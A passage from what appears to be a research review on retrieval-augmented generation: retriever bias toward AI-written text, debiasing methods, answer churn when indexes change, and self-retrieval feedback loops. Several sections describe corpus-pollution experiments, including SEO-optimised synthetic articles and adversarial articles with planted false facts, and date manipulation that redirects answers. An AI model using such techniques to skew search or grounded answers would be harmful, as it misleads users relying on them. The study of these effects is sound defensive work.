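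Some of the fine-tuned retrievers also worked badly. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, AugTriever All ranked a relevant text first for only 9.3% of the 300 SciFact questions, down from 47.4%. Its 68% share is therefore 19 out of only 28 questions. The Contriever result is more reliable because the team used a public version that still worked well.

The last two columns are the clearest evidence that training text matters. Fine-tuning on AI rewrites instead of the human originals raised the AI share in every row, although the questions and facts were the same. For Contriever on NQ320K, the share rose from 26% to 62%. Part of this effect could come from retrievers learning particular passages rather than a general style, since the training and test passages came from the same collection.

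The team also checked whether each retriever gave its higher score to the version with lower perplexity. If perplexity explained the preference, this should happen in well over half of the pairs. It happened in close to 50% of pairs or fewer, for example 42.2% for Contriever on SciFact before fine-tuning and 46.1% after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. This is evidence against the perplexity explanation, but the perplexity measurements may be poor because the team calculated them by attaching a standard word-prediction layer to retrievers whose internal representations had changed during training.

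### How relevance labels can teach a shortcut

Huang and colleagues suggest why fine-tuning would create the preference. Fine-tuning trains a retriever to score relevant passages above irrelevant ones. If the relevant passages are also better edited on average, the retriever can learn to score polished text higher. AI text is usually polished, so it would score higher too, even when it is no more relevant.

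They first tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets and measured how much of the first five results was AI text, giving more weight to higher places. The results fell into three groups:

- Five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels leaned towards AI text on every dataset. Their average AI shares were 55–56%, and single results ranged from just over 50% to 67%.
- Five general-purpose embedding models varied. One of them, BCE, had an AI share of only 18% on a set of climate claims.
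- Three retrievers trained without relevance labels also varied. SimCSE preferred human text on 13 of the 14 datasets, while Contriever preferred it on some and AI text on others.

The team then fine-tuned the last three on MS MARCO. On MS MARCO questions, Contriever's AI share rose from 36% to 49%, and SimCSE's from 31% to 53%. Of the 42 combinations of retriever and dataset, 34 moved towards AI text. The other eight had started with a preference for AI text, which became weaker. On HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, Contriever's share fell from 64% to 50%, for example. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO therefore seems to pull retrievers towards a similar, mild preference for AI text.

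The rewrites were often shorter than the originals, and earlier research had found that retrievers tend to favour short passages. The team therefore repeated the test with new AI versions that were longer than the human ones. The preference became weaker, so length probably explains part of the original effect, but the five retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured AI text in 64 of 70 combinations.

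To test the proposed shortcut, the team compared passages that people had marked as relevant with the rest of MS MARCO. The marked passages had lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary, and AI rewrites differed from human text in the same two ways. The differences were modest. The team then trained new retrievers that differed only in their examples of irrelevant passages. The standard method takes some of these examples from the whole collection, where the writing is less polished, and it produced an average AI share of 55%. The share fell to 51% when all the irrelevant examples were passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions, which made polish a much less useful clue.

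Across 57.6 million pairs of questions and documents, the correlation between perplexity and the relevance score was between −0.02 and −0.03. Perplexity therefore accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Most of the variation comes from differences in the documents' subjects, though, so a small effect could still decide which of two near-identical passages ranks higher.

The studies now agree that retrievers fine-tuned on MS MARCO usually have a mild preference for AI rewrites. Two research groups have found that retrievers without this training often lack the preference, so it is unlikely to be built in. It is less clear what in the training data causes it. Perplexity may be one of several surface features that retrievers learn, but Xion and Nejdl's results count against it being the main one. Huang and colleagues describe relevance labels as a plausible contributor rather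 than the only cause. Nobody has explained why some human-written training sets, such as NQ320K, shift retrievers towards human text.

The size of the effect in current search products is also unknown. Most of these retrievers came out between 2020 and 2024, and search companies rarely disclose what they use. The preference seems to persist with newer AI text, though. When Huang and colleagues replaced the Llama 2 rewrites with text from the newer Qwen3-32B, the five retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured the AI versions on all five datasets tested.

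### Keyword search follows the wording of the question

BM25 isn't trained on examples of relevant passages, so such training can't give it a source bias. It can still favour one source if that source uses more of the question's words. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared BM25 and three other keyword methods on human texts and AI rewrites. The methods favoured human text when people wrote the questions, but AI text when GPT-4 had rephrased them.

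If a company switched from searching with employees' own words to searching with queries written by a language model, keyword search would return more AI-generated documents even if the corpus stayed the same.

### An experiment with AI articles built to rank well

Paired rewrites isolate the effect of style, but people who publish AI-generated articles usually want them to rank well. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), researchers at the South Korean search company NAVER, simulated this kind of publishing in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*.

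The study used 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and ten web documents for each, collected through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, then wrote 20 articles per question, each combining a random selection of the ten documents. The model was prompted to act as a specialist in search engine optimisation and to include keywords with high BM25 weights.

The experiment ran for 20 rounds. In each round the team added one synthetic article per question, so the pool for a question grew from ten documents to 30. BM25 or a language-model ranker, also GPT-5-nano, chose the top ten. The same model then answered the question, and the larger GPT-5-mini judged whether the answer matched the reference answer in MS MARCO. The researchers tracked three rates:

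- The pool contamination rate is the AI-generated share of all documents in the pool.
- The exposure contamination rate is the AI-generated share of the top ten.
- The citation contamination rate is the AI-generated share of the documents that the answering model cites.

| Pool rate | BM25: exposure | BM25: citation | BM25: correct answers | LLM ranker: exposure | LLM ranker: citation | LLM ranker: correct answers |
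|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

By the last round, about 80% of the top ten was synthetic, but the share of correct answers had barely changed. Yu and colleagues call this "deceptively healthy", because someone who monitors only accuracy would not notice that AI-generated articles had replaced most of the human evidence.

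About 80% of the rankers' top ten documents were synthetic, compared with an average of 67% if the ten had been chosen at random from the final pool. Most of the exposure therefore came from the number of synthetic articles in the pool, and the rankers added a little over one more to the top ten. In a pool that was one-third synthetic, which is closer to current estimates for the web, the synthetic share of the top ten was 10 to 12 percentage points above the share in the pool.

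The quality of these articles could also explain why they ranked well. Each one combined information from several pages that Google had already ranked highly. The judge classified 66.8% of the synthetic articles as correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals, so a ranker that favoured good answers would have favoured them too. For BM25, the added keywords are a likely cause, since the 2025 study by Huang and colleagues found that keyword methods favour human text when people write the questions. The experiment shows that AI articles designed to rank well can do so, but not whether rankers favour AI style itself.

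The second part of the experiment makes style an even less likely explanation. The team created another 20 articles per question without using the original documents. GPT-5-nano wrote an attention-grabbing draft, then replaced names, numbers and other facts with plausible errors. When these articles made up 67% of the pool, they filled only 19.0% of BM25's top ten, far less than random selection would have given them. Their share under the language-model ranker was only 0.09%, even though that ranker used the same model that had written them. AI authorship alone did not secure a high rank with either ranker.

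Yu and colleagues still regard 19% as a serious weakness in BM25, and the share was 24.3% when half the pool was adversarial. These figures count every article from the adversarial set as harmful, although the judge classified 38.4% of them as correct. The answering model used almost none of the adversarial articles, which never made up more than 0.5% of its citations. With BM25, correct answers fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, or by 26 questions in 1,000, and some of that drop could be chance. If the decline is real, the adversarial articles may have done harm mainly by displacing useful documents.

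The researchers also describe a severe loss of source diversity in the first experiment, but their three rates measure only how much of the evidence is synthetic. The synthetic articles all drew on the same ten pages, so they could preserve much of the original information. A reader who sees eight articles that agree may still mistake them for eight independent sources.

### Debiasing methods and their costs

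Developers can try to reduce source bias during training or correct the retriever's scores afterwards. Dai and colleagues proposed penalising a retriever during training when it favours the AI version of a text, with a setting that controls how much of the preference to remove.

Another training method is to choose different irrelevant examples, as Huang and colleagues did in their test of the shortcut. This removed most of the preference but made the retriever slightly worse. The average ranking score, which is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top, fell from 0.493 to 0.475. The effect varied a lot between datasets. The score fell from 0.706 to 0.640 on one set of web questions but rose slightly on a set of medical questions. The usual irrelevant examples closely resemble the right answer, so a retriever that never sees them gets less practice at telling such passages apart.

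Wang and colleagues' method, Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), corrects the scores of an already trained retriever. It uses 128 pairs of human and AI texts to estimate how much perplexity affects the score, then removes that effect from every document's score. The operator can calculate each document's perplexity in advance and store it in the index.

The table shows some of the results. The bias figure is the difference between the ranking scores of the human and AI versions, as a percentage of their average. Negative values mean a preference for AI text.

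| Retriever and test set | Bias before | Bias after | Ranking score before | Ranking score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, web questions (DL19) | −23.7 | +5.9 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| BERT, COVID-19 research | −39.6 | −18.4 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| TAS-B, COVID-19 research | −73.4 | −37.4 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| ANCE, scientific papers (SCIDOCS) | −1.6 | +26.3 | 12.7 | 12.3 |

The ranking score fell by less than two points in most of the 18 combinations tested, but BERT's fell by almost eight points on COVID-19 research. CDC can also overcorrect. ANCE had almost no preference on scientific papers, but with CDC it had a sizeable preference for human text. The team estimated the correction from web questions and applied it to other subjects, where the original preference was sometimes much weaker.

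Huang and colleagues' other method adjusts the embeddings. They average the difference between the embeddings of AI and human versions of about 1,100 passages, which gives a direction associated with AI text. They then remove each passage's component along that direction. If *v* is the passage's embedding and *n* is the direction, scaled to length one, the new embedding is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot n)\,n$$

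This takes one simple calculation per passage and no retraining. Across 14 datasets, it left 13% of the retriever ANCE's average preference for AI text and 68% of DRAGON's. In a direct comparison with CDC on five datasets, an average of 51% of the preference remained after this method and 65% after CDC. A single direction can't capture every difference between AI and human writing. For one passage, the change from human to AI text was partly opposite to the average change.

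Yu and colleagues suggest filters that flag suspicious pages, such as fluent pages that cite few sources, before they enter the index. They did not test these filters. One filter relies on perplexity, so it could also exclude well-known or carefully edited human texts.

CDC has a similar problem, since it lowers the relative rank of any predictable text, including text written by people. Removing source bias also does not guarantee better answers. In the NAVER experiment's first set, the AI articles were correct more often than the human pages, so a ranker that demoted them for their style could have given the model worse evidence.

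## How much answers change when only the corpus changes

A new document in the top-k changes the answer only if the model uses it. When the document conflicts with what the model learned in training, the model may follow the document, keep the answer from its training, mention both, or give an answer that matches neither.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

A model usually follows a document when it is the only one provided. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film, and put a sentence with a wrong answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models first answered from their own knowledge and were then shown the sentence as a new source that disagreed, Claude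 followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%.

Models are less likely to change their answers about well-known facts. In the version where the model answered first, Llama 4 Maverick followed the wrong sentence for 84.6% of subjects in the third with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 53.8% in the third with the most. Answers also depend on the instructions. When told to answer based only on the document, the models followed it nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document in 6–71% of cases, depending on the model.

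A grounded system usually gives the model the evidence before it answers, which resembles the version with rates near 100%. But these rates are probably too high for ordinary use. A web page rarely states the answer as directly as one invented sentence, and the models may never have learned some of the obscure facts, in which case the evidence contradicted nothing they had learned.

Ahmed and colleagues found the same deference with real documents. The models they tested often gave up a correct answer when shown an outdated document, and they followed the matching current document in 97–100% of trials. Sometimes a model identified a document as superseded or uncertain and still answered from it.

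With several documents, the outcome is harder to predict. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models with web search on questions whose answers change quickly. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 70.1% correctly. To find out why the two best models failed, the team gave them only the documents needed for the answer, then repeated the test with the other search results added. The main problem was that a model could answer correctly from the needed documents alone but went wrong when it also saw conflicting ones.

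*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone can't show whether a model relied on the retrieved evidence or on its training. If a correct answer came from training, replacing the evidence may not change it. Measuring how often a whole system's answers depend on its corpus therefore requires changing only the corpus and asking the same questions again.

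### Subtracting the changes that happen by chance

Ning and co-author Xueqi Li did this in the experiment with Darth Vader's Star Destroyer. To allow for chance variation, they asked each question twice on each snapshot. Their measure, excess answer churn, is the rate at which answers from the same snapshot agree, minus the rate at which answers from different snapshots agree.

For one question, call the two answers from the old snapshot *L*₁ and *L*₂, and the two from the new snapshot *H*₁ and *H*₂. Let *k* be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The question's contribution is then

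$$d = \frac{k(L_1,L_2)+k(H_1,H_2)}{2} - \frac{k(L_1,H_1)+k(L_1,H_2)+k(L_2,H_1)+k(L_2,H_2)}{4}$$

Excess answer churn is the average of *d* over all questions. The table works through four cases, with letters for different answers.

| Old snapshot | New snapshot | Agreement within snapshots | Agreement across snapshots | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | B, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, A | A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
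| A, A | B, C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A, B | A, B | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

When the answers go from A, A to B, B, the two answers within each snapshot match and none of the four cross-snapshot pairs do, so *d* is 1 − 0 = 1. When they go from A, A to A, B, one of the two within-snapshot pairs matches and two of the four cross-snapshot pairs do, so *d* is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. In the second case, someone who saved only the last answer from each snapshot would see A become B and count a change.

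A single question can have a negative *d*, as in the last row. Ning and Li keep these values because they offset the questions where the answers change from A, A to B, B by chance, so *d* averages zero if the corpus has no effect.

In the leave-policy example, the probability of "five" falls from 95% to 2% when the new policy replaces the old one. If "ten" is the only other answer, the expected *d* is the square of that change, 0.93², or about 0.86. If the probability of "five" instead rose from 50% to 60%, the expected *d* would be 0.1², or 0.01. Excess churn therefore mostly reflects questions where the system switches from one answer to another. Small shifts add little to it even if they affect many questions, so it isn't the percentage of questions whose answers changed.

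### Growing a web corpus from one part to seven

The corpus was FineWeb, a large collection of web text that the search service had already divided into seven parts, called shards. Ning and Li let a system using DeepSeek V4 Flash search one shard, the first three, or all seven, and also ran it with no documents. For the main test, they used 400 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and collected 3,200 answers. They had registered the questions, the main comparison (one shard against seven) and the success criteria in advance.

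For each question, a DeepSeek model then compared all 28 pairs of the eight answers and judged whether the two answers in each pair gave the same fact. It was not shown which snapshot each answer came from or what the correct answer was.

Answers from different snapshots disagreed in content 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for repeats on the same snapshot, so the excess answer churn was 10.25 percentage points. Chance accounted for roughly half of the disagreement that a simple before-and-after comparison would have found. Wording differed in 81.2% of cross-snapshot pairs and 74.75% of same-snapshot repeats, an excess of 6.4 points.

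Ning and Li repeated the test on 200 questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA. They also reran 100 of the Natural Questions items with a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. A "stable flip" in the table is a question where the two old answers match each other, the two new answers match each other, and the old and new answers differ, so *d* is 1.

| Test | Excess churn in content (points) | 95% interval | Change in accuracy (points) | Stable flips |
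|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, V4 Flash | 10.25 | 7.2 to 13.4 | −1.5 | 40 of 400 |
| TriviaQA, V4 Flash | 2.1 | 0.1 to 4.5 | +1.25 | 5 of 200 |
| Natural Questions subset, V4 Pro | 8.75 | 4.0 to 14.25 | +3.0 | 6 of 100 |

The effect on TriviaQA was much smaller and only just distinguishable from zero. The model could probably already answer more of these questions without help. With no documents, it matched the reference answer for 68% of TriviaQA questions and about 18% of Natural Questions, although the strict scoring makes the second figure too low. V4 Pro's result was close to V4 Flash's excess of 9.25 points on the same 100 questions.

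The 40 stable flips account for 10 of the 10.25 points on Natural Questions. The effect was concentrated in a tenth of the questions, while gains and losses in agreement on the rest nearly cancelled out. Ning and Li defined stable flips only after completing the main analysis, and chance can produce them too. A model equally likely to give either of two answers produces the pattern one time in eight. But the chance rate can't exceed a quarter of the repeat disagreement, or 2.7% here, so chance alone would produce at most about 11 flips in 400 questions on average, well below the 40 observed.

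Some flips made answers worse and others improved them. With three shards, the system had already switched from the *Devastator*, which matched the reference answer, to the *Executor*, which didn't. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in *Line of Duty*, the system still replied "UNKNOWN" with three shards and gave the correct name, Polly Walker, only with all seven.

Other flips made the answer neither clearly better nor clearly worse. One question asked for the top three in the Grand National, a British horse race, without naming a year. With one shard, the system twice listed the leading horses of 2013. With seven shards, it twice listed those of 2019.

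### Most of the evidence changed, but most answers didn't

Growing the corpus replaced most of the retrieved documents. On average, the top eight before and after had only 1.2 documents in common on Natural Questions and 1.1 on TriviaQA. More than a quarter of the questions had none in common, and no question kept all eight. Answers from different snapshots still agreed in content 78.9% of the time on Natural Questions and 94.6% on TriviaQA.

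An operator who monitors only the retrieved documents would therefore overestimate the effect on users. Questions with stable flips had slightly less overlap than the others (0.8 documents against 1.2), but the difference was too uncertain to make overlap a useful warning sign. The experiment also can't identify which document caused a flip, because so many changed at once.

The model's answers without documents are a partial check on what it already knew. It gave a consistent answer without documents to 29 of the 40 flipped questions. That answer matched only the one-shard answer in 11 cases, only the seven-shard answer in 10, and neither in 8. Adding documents therefore moved the model away from its original answer about as often as it moved the model back to it.

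Comparing only the first and last snapshots can miss changes. Between one shard and three, 29 questions had stable flips, and between three and seven, 26 did. Twelve questions flipped both times, and six of those returned to their original answer. An operator who compared only the first and last snapshots would have missed these six, although users would have received a different answer at three shards.

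In this test, adding the first shard to a system with no documents produced an excess churn of 10.6 points. The later sevenfold expansion, which changed the documents the model could find, altered the answers about as much.

### How average accuracy hides the changes

On Natural Questions, accuracy fell only from 16.6% to 15.1%. To investigate this drop, Ning and Li paired the first answer to each question from one snapshot with the first answer from the other, and did the same with the second answers, which gave two pairs per question.

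| Change from one shard to seven | Natural Questions (800 pairs) | TriviaQA (400 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference, then didn't | 46 | 30 |
| Didn't match, then did | 34 | 35 |
| Two different answers, neither matching | 155 | 12 |
| Net change in matches | −12 (−1.5 points) | +5 (+1.25 points) |

Average accuracy reflects only the difference between gains and losses. On TriviaQA, 35 pairs changed from not matching to matching and 30 changed the other way, so the average shows a net gain of five even though 65 pairs changed. A company could rebuild an index and see the same score, even though a different group of employees now gets wrong answers. These counts include chance variation, so they illustrate how changes cancel out but don't measure the effect of the corpus.

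Strict scoring also hides some changes on Natural Questions. An answer counts as correct only if its whole text matches a reference answer after a standard clean-up, so a correct but wordy answer fails. In 35 of the 40 stable flips, none of the four answers matched. One question asked when Rachel had her baby, and the answer changed from 4 April 2002 to 16 May 2002 without affecting the score. More lenient scoring would have caught some of these changes. Strict scoring and cancellation are therefore both major reasons why the drop in accuracy on this set is small, while cancellation is the main reason on TriviaQA.

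When facts change, the answer key can go out of date, and a system that correctly picks up a new fact can then lose points. When Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers in their question set, 76% of the errors they found arose because the answer had changed since someone wrote it down, and another 10% because the reference page no longer supported the answer.

### How far the result applies

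The experiment is good evidence that a larger corpus can change a system's answers, but its 10.25 points are not a typical rate. The experiment always added the shards in the same order, so it can't separate the effect of a larger corpus from the effect of these particular documents. Another order might have produced more or less churn. It also tested only additions, and a sevenfold expansion is far bigger than a routine index update.

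The system was not well tuned, since its accuracy on both sets of questions was higher with no documents than with any of the three corpora. A better retriever might have found the right document in both snapshots and so produced less churn. But the questions were short, factual and about public subjects, and answers about a company's private rules may depend more on the documents.

Both models came from DeepSeek. The V4 Pro test also used a different connection to the provider, so it can't isolate the effect of the model. A judge from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, matched 95.7% of the original judgments on a sample of 50 questions and gave a similar excess churn (11.0 points against 9.5). No people checked the judgments. Ning and Li tested only a system that searches once. An AI agent that searches repeatedly might correct an early mistake or build on it. Their paper is a preprint,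 and they call for tests with other models and with real updates over time.

### Small edits to documents

In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) tested the effect of editing documents rather than adding them. They took 300 questions from each of five collections, four about financial reports and one about fictional people and places. They kept only questions that the system consistently answered correctly with its documents and incorrectly without them, so that the answers depended on the corpus.

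The team then altered the documents, rebuilt the index and asked the questions again. For each edit, they used a judge model to check whether the facts needed for the answer were still intact. If they were, the answer should have stayed the same. If not, the system should have changed its answer, acknowledged the conflict or declined to answer. The table gives the share of cases in which the system did not respond as it should have, from the lowest to the highest of the five collections.

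| Edit to the documents | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Adding a plausible statement that contradicts the answer | 11.5–27.6% |
| Adding sentences on unrelated subjects | 2.9–11.4% |
| Adding typing errors | 2.3–9.0% |
| Adding garbled sentences | 1.9–8.2% |
| Adding on-topic sentences with no information | 1.4–7.8% |
| Adding pieces of code, web addresses or data | 1.3–7.4% |

Even typing errors that left the facts intact sometimes changed an answer. This system was unusually fragile because it gave the model only one passage by default. Between them, retrieving more passages, using a stronger model and adding a language-model ranker repaired 43.1% of the failures. The failure rates include some chance variation because Kim and colleagues did not subtract the rate at which answers changed on repeat runs, but they selected questions that were answered consistently, which should keep that variation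 small.

Kim and colleagues' results also support the point about averages. They compared their before-and-after test with RAGAS, a common evaluation toolkit that scores an answer and its passages on one snapshot at a time. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of faults a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best RAGAS measure reached 0.570, while the before-and-after test scored at least 0.927 in every collection.

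Rewriting a document can change a system's answers even when the writer means to keep its content. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about Wikinews articles, using either the originals or AI rewrites as the documents. Accuracy changed little with ChatGPT's rewrites but fell clearly with Gemini's, probably because some rewrites dropped or blurred details needed to answer the questions.

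An answer can change even when every word of the text stays the same. Some crawling tools record the date when they collected a page, and a system may pass this date to the model. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, each with its revision date. In one example, the older version listed the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one with the Boston Bruins. The question asked for his team on 16 July 2025, after the newer revision, so the right answer was the Bruins.

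The team then changed only the collection dates. In one arrangement, the newer version's collection date was the day the question asked about, and the older version's was a day later. Swapping the two dates lowered accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 points in five open models across 595 pages. For Qwen 2.5 72B, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. The models tended to choose whichever version had a collection date matching the question, although that date does not show when the facts changed.

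A routine crawl could create this situation if a service cached the current page yesterday and collects an old copy from another website today. When a user asks about today, the old copy's collection date matches the question. Oh and colleagues tested this pattern on 497 pages and found drops of 29.0 to 39.6 points. Telling the models to ignore collection dates did not solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were much less affected, so the effect may matter mainly for systems built on smaller or older models. It is also unclear how many systems include collection dates in their prompts.

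### Replaying dated snapshots

Tests with dated copies of a corpus most closely resemble real drift. Lewis and colleagues ran an early one with Wikipedia copies from December 2016 and December 2018. Using an index of each copy in turn, they asked the same model about 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between the two dates.

| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
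|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

With the newer index, the system still gave some old answers, probably because pages about a new leader often mention the previous one. The team chose only positions whose holder had changed, so these questions show how strongly a changed fact can affect answers, but not how common such changes are.

*Atlas* (2022) describes a similar test with a later system. Its developers trained it on answers from 2017, then replaced its 2017 Wikipedia index with one from 2020 without further training. Its accuracy on the 2020 answers rose to roughly its level on the 2017 ones, a little over 50%. Among several Wikipedia copies they tried on Natural Questions, the one from December 2018, close to when the questions were collected, gave the best results. An index can therefore lower a benchmark score by being too new as well as too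 old.

A more recent comparison found little change. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a test of whether search agents refuse questions when they should, ran a large Qwen 3.5 model on 889 questions with Wikipedia copies from 2018 and 2019. None of the five averages it compares changed by more than 1.9 points. That was enough to check that the choice of snapshot did not drive the paper's main findings, which was the purpose of the comparison. But individual answers may have changed in both directions without moving the averages much.

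Other projects have suitable snapshots but don't compare the answers a model would write. Kuissi and colleagues compared retrieval from code repositories a year apart, and *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of search rankings as documents and queries change. To estimate excess churn over time, a team could use a series of such snapshots, ask a fixed model the same questions at least twice on each date, and subtract the disagreement between repeated answers from the same date, as Ning and Li did.

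Replaying the open web as it was on a past date is harder than replaying Wikipedia, because newer material can leak in. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, uses a web search that tries to return only content from before a chosen date. In a test of this search, a model forecast 150 events whose outcomes were already known, and its forecasts were about as good as the prediction market's at the time. When the search only filtered pages by publication date, the model beat the market by 0.052 on the Brier score, which averages the squared error of the forecasts. This was probably because some pages with an early publication date contained later information.

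Even the better snapshot did not recreate past search results, because it slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent after the chosen date. An ordinary live search favours them about as much. A replay like this can therefore give the model text that existed in March, ranked partly by what became popular in June.

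## What happens when AI systems retrieve their own writing

A model's answer can become evidence for its later answers. Druck and Smith, who also estimated how many of the pages ChatGPT cites are AI-generated, give the example of someone asking a model for the best NBA player of all time. Michael Jordan and LeBron James appear in nearly every answer, while Hakeem Olajuwon and Larry Bird appear only sometimes. A few people then publish articles based on answers that happen to mention Olajuwon. The next time someone asks, a search returns those articles, and the model reads and cites them. Olajuwon now appears more often and Bird less often, and new articles based on these answers widen the gap.

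These articles are self-authored documents because the same model writes and later retrieves them. Each round's output becomes part of the next round's evidence, so a chance difference between two answers can grow into a lasting one.

### How this differs from model collapse

Model collapse happens when developers train each new model on the previous model's output. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) describes how the rare parts of the original data disappear and the model drifts towards a poor approximation. Druck and Smith compare this to reweighting a die by its own results. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, the chance that at least one number never comes up is about 73%. If a number is missing, a new die weighted by those rolls could never show it, and neither could any later die.

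The retrieval loop doesn't involve retraining, so the model's weights stay the same. In the formula from the first section, only the second factor changes. The model can therefore still give its original answers if the articles it wrote are removed from the index. But the loop can also change answers faster than retraining, because a new article is a tiny part of a training set and perhaps a tenth of the evidence for one question.

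Keeping the original human text also helps less in retrieval than in training. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which models did not collapse when synthetic text was added to earlier data instead of replacing it, though another study found collapse even when only a small share of the data was synthetic. In a grounded system, a human page can stay in the corpus but have no effect because it no longer ranks among the top-k results the system retrieves.

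### An early simulation with factual questions

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated the loop with 200 questions from each of four collections. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, first answered every question without documents, and the researchers added the answers to a corpus of human text. In each later round, the models answered from retrieved documents, and the researchers removed phrases that revealed AI authorship before adding the new answers to the index. They ran ten rounds in total.

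At first, the AI text mostly helped retrieval. On TriviaQA, the share of questions for which BM25's first five results contained the right answer rose from 62.5% to 82.0%. Over the next nine rounds, that share fell by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on another collection, PopQA. By the end, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results in all four collections. The volume of AI text is probably a large part of the reason. If every round added five texts per question, as the first did, each question had 50 AI texts by the end, enough to fill the top 50.

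The models' answers nevertheless stayed about as accurate as before. Chen and colleagues found that the top five results for a question had become either all right or all wrong. By the tenth round, they nearly always contained the correct answer when the model answered correctly and almost never did when it answered incorrectly. In earlier rounds, the results for a wrongly answered question had often included a page with the right answer that the model failed to use. AI text with the wrong answer later pushed that page out of the top five. This lowered the retrieval score but not answer accuracy, because the model had already been getting those questions wrong.

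In the later rounds, fewer than 1% of answers switched between right and wrong from one round to the next. The loop therefore mostly preserved existing mistakes. A better model added at that point would have had less chance of correcting them, because the evidence no longer included the right answer.

### Three simulations of the loop

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith used newer models and questions without a single correct answer. Most of the questions were comparisons, which they call entity questions, and the rest were more general editorial questions. They ran 1,528 simulations using 1,019 different questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

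Each run began with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question. In every round, the model answered the question ten times from the same evidence. The model then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, with an instruction not to change the answer. The three designs differ in how these articles enter the evidence:

- In Replace All, self-authored articles replace every document after each round, for ten rounds.
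- In Replace One, a self-authored article replaces one original document per round, for 20 rounds.
- In Search, one self-authored article per round joins a pool that keeps the originals, for up to 30 rounds. An embedding search selects the ten most relevant passages from the pool.

For entity questions, a round counts as collapsed if all ten answers name exactly the same entities. For editorial questions, a round counts as collapsed if GPT-5.2 judges the answers in every pair it checks to be paraphrases. It checks only ten of the 45 possible pairs, a limit set to save money. This makes the editorial test slightly lenient, because if nine answers match and one differs, ten pairs chosen at random will all miss the different one about 8% of the time.

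Of the 1,528 runs, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. A total of 126 runs (8.2%) across the separate experiments already met the definition of collapse in the first round, before the model received any article it had written. The table gives the share of questions that met the definition in the first and last rounds.

| Design and model | Entity questions, first round | Entity questions, last round | Editorial questions, first round | Editorial questions, last round |
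|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% | 88.1% | 29.8% | 91.2% |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% | 88.1% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3% | 80.0% | 6.7% | 68.9% |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7% | 91.7% | 11.1% | 97.8% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2.0% | 77.2% | 31.6% | 75.4% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 (844 other questions) | 7.0% | 73.9% | 7.8% | 83.3% |

The editorial figures for GPT-5.2 Chat need the most care. In the Search design, nearly a third of the editorial questions had collapsed at the start, so self-authored articles account for at most 44 of the 75 percentage points. The starting rates are also noisy. Replace All and Replace One began with the same 57 questions and the same kind of evidence, but their starting rates differ by almost nine percentage points, or five questions.

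Collapse often came quickly, and a single self-authored article had most of the immediate effect of replacing every document. In Replace One, 22.8% of entity questions had collapsed after a self-authored article replaced one of the five to ten documents. In Replace All, 28.7% had collapsed at the same point, after self-authored articles replaced all of them.

Chance partly determines which names remain in the answers. When asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site, GPT-5.2 at first named the streamer xQc in half of its answers. By the fifth round, it named him in all ten answers and no longer mentioned Ninja, whom it had often named before. Nine runs of this question ended with different sets of streamers. Even names that appeared in all ten first-round answers dropped out about 7–10% of the time. *Half-Life*, for example, was at first in every answer about the best video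 games of all time but later appeared in none.

A person who asks a question once would not notice any of this, but an operator who asks it repeatedly would see the answers agree more and more, and could mistake this for greater reliability.

### Whether a model prefers its own writing

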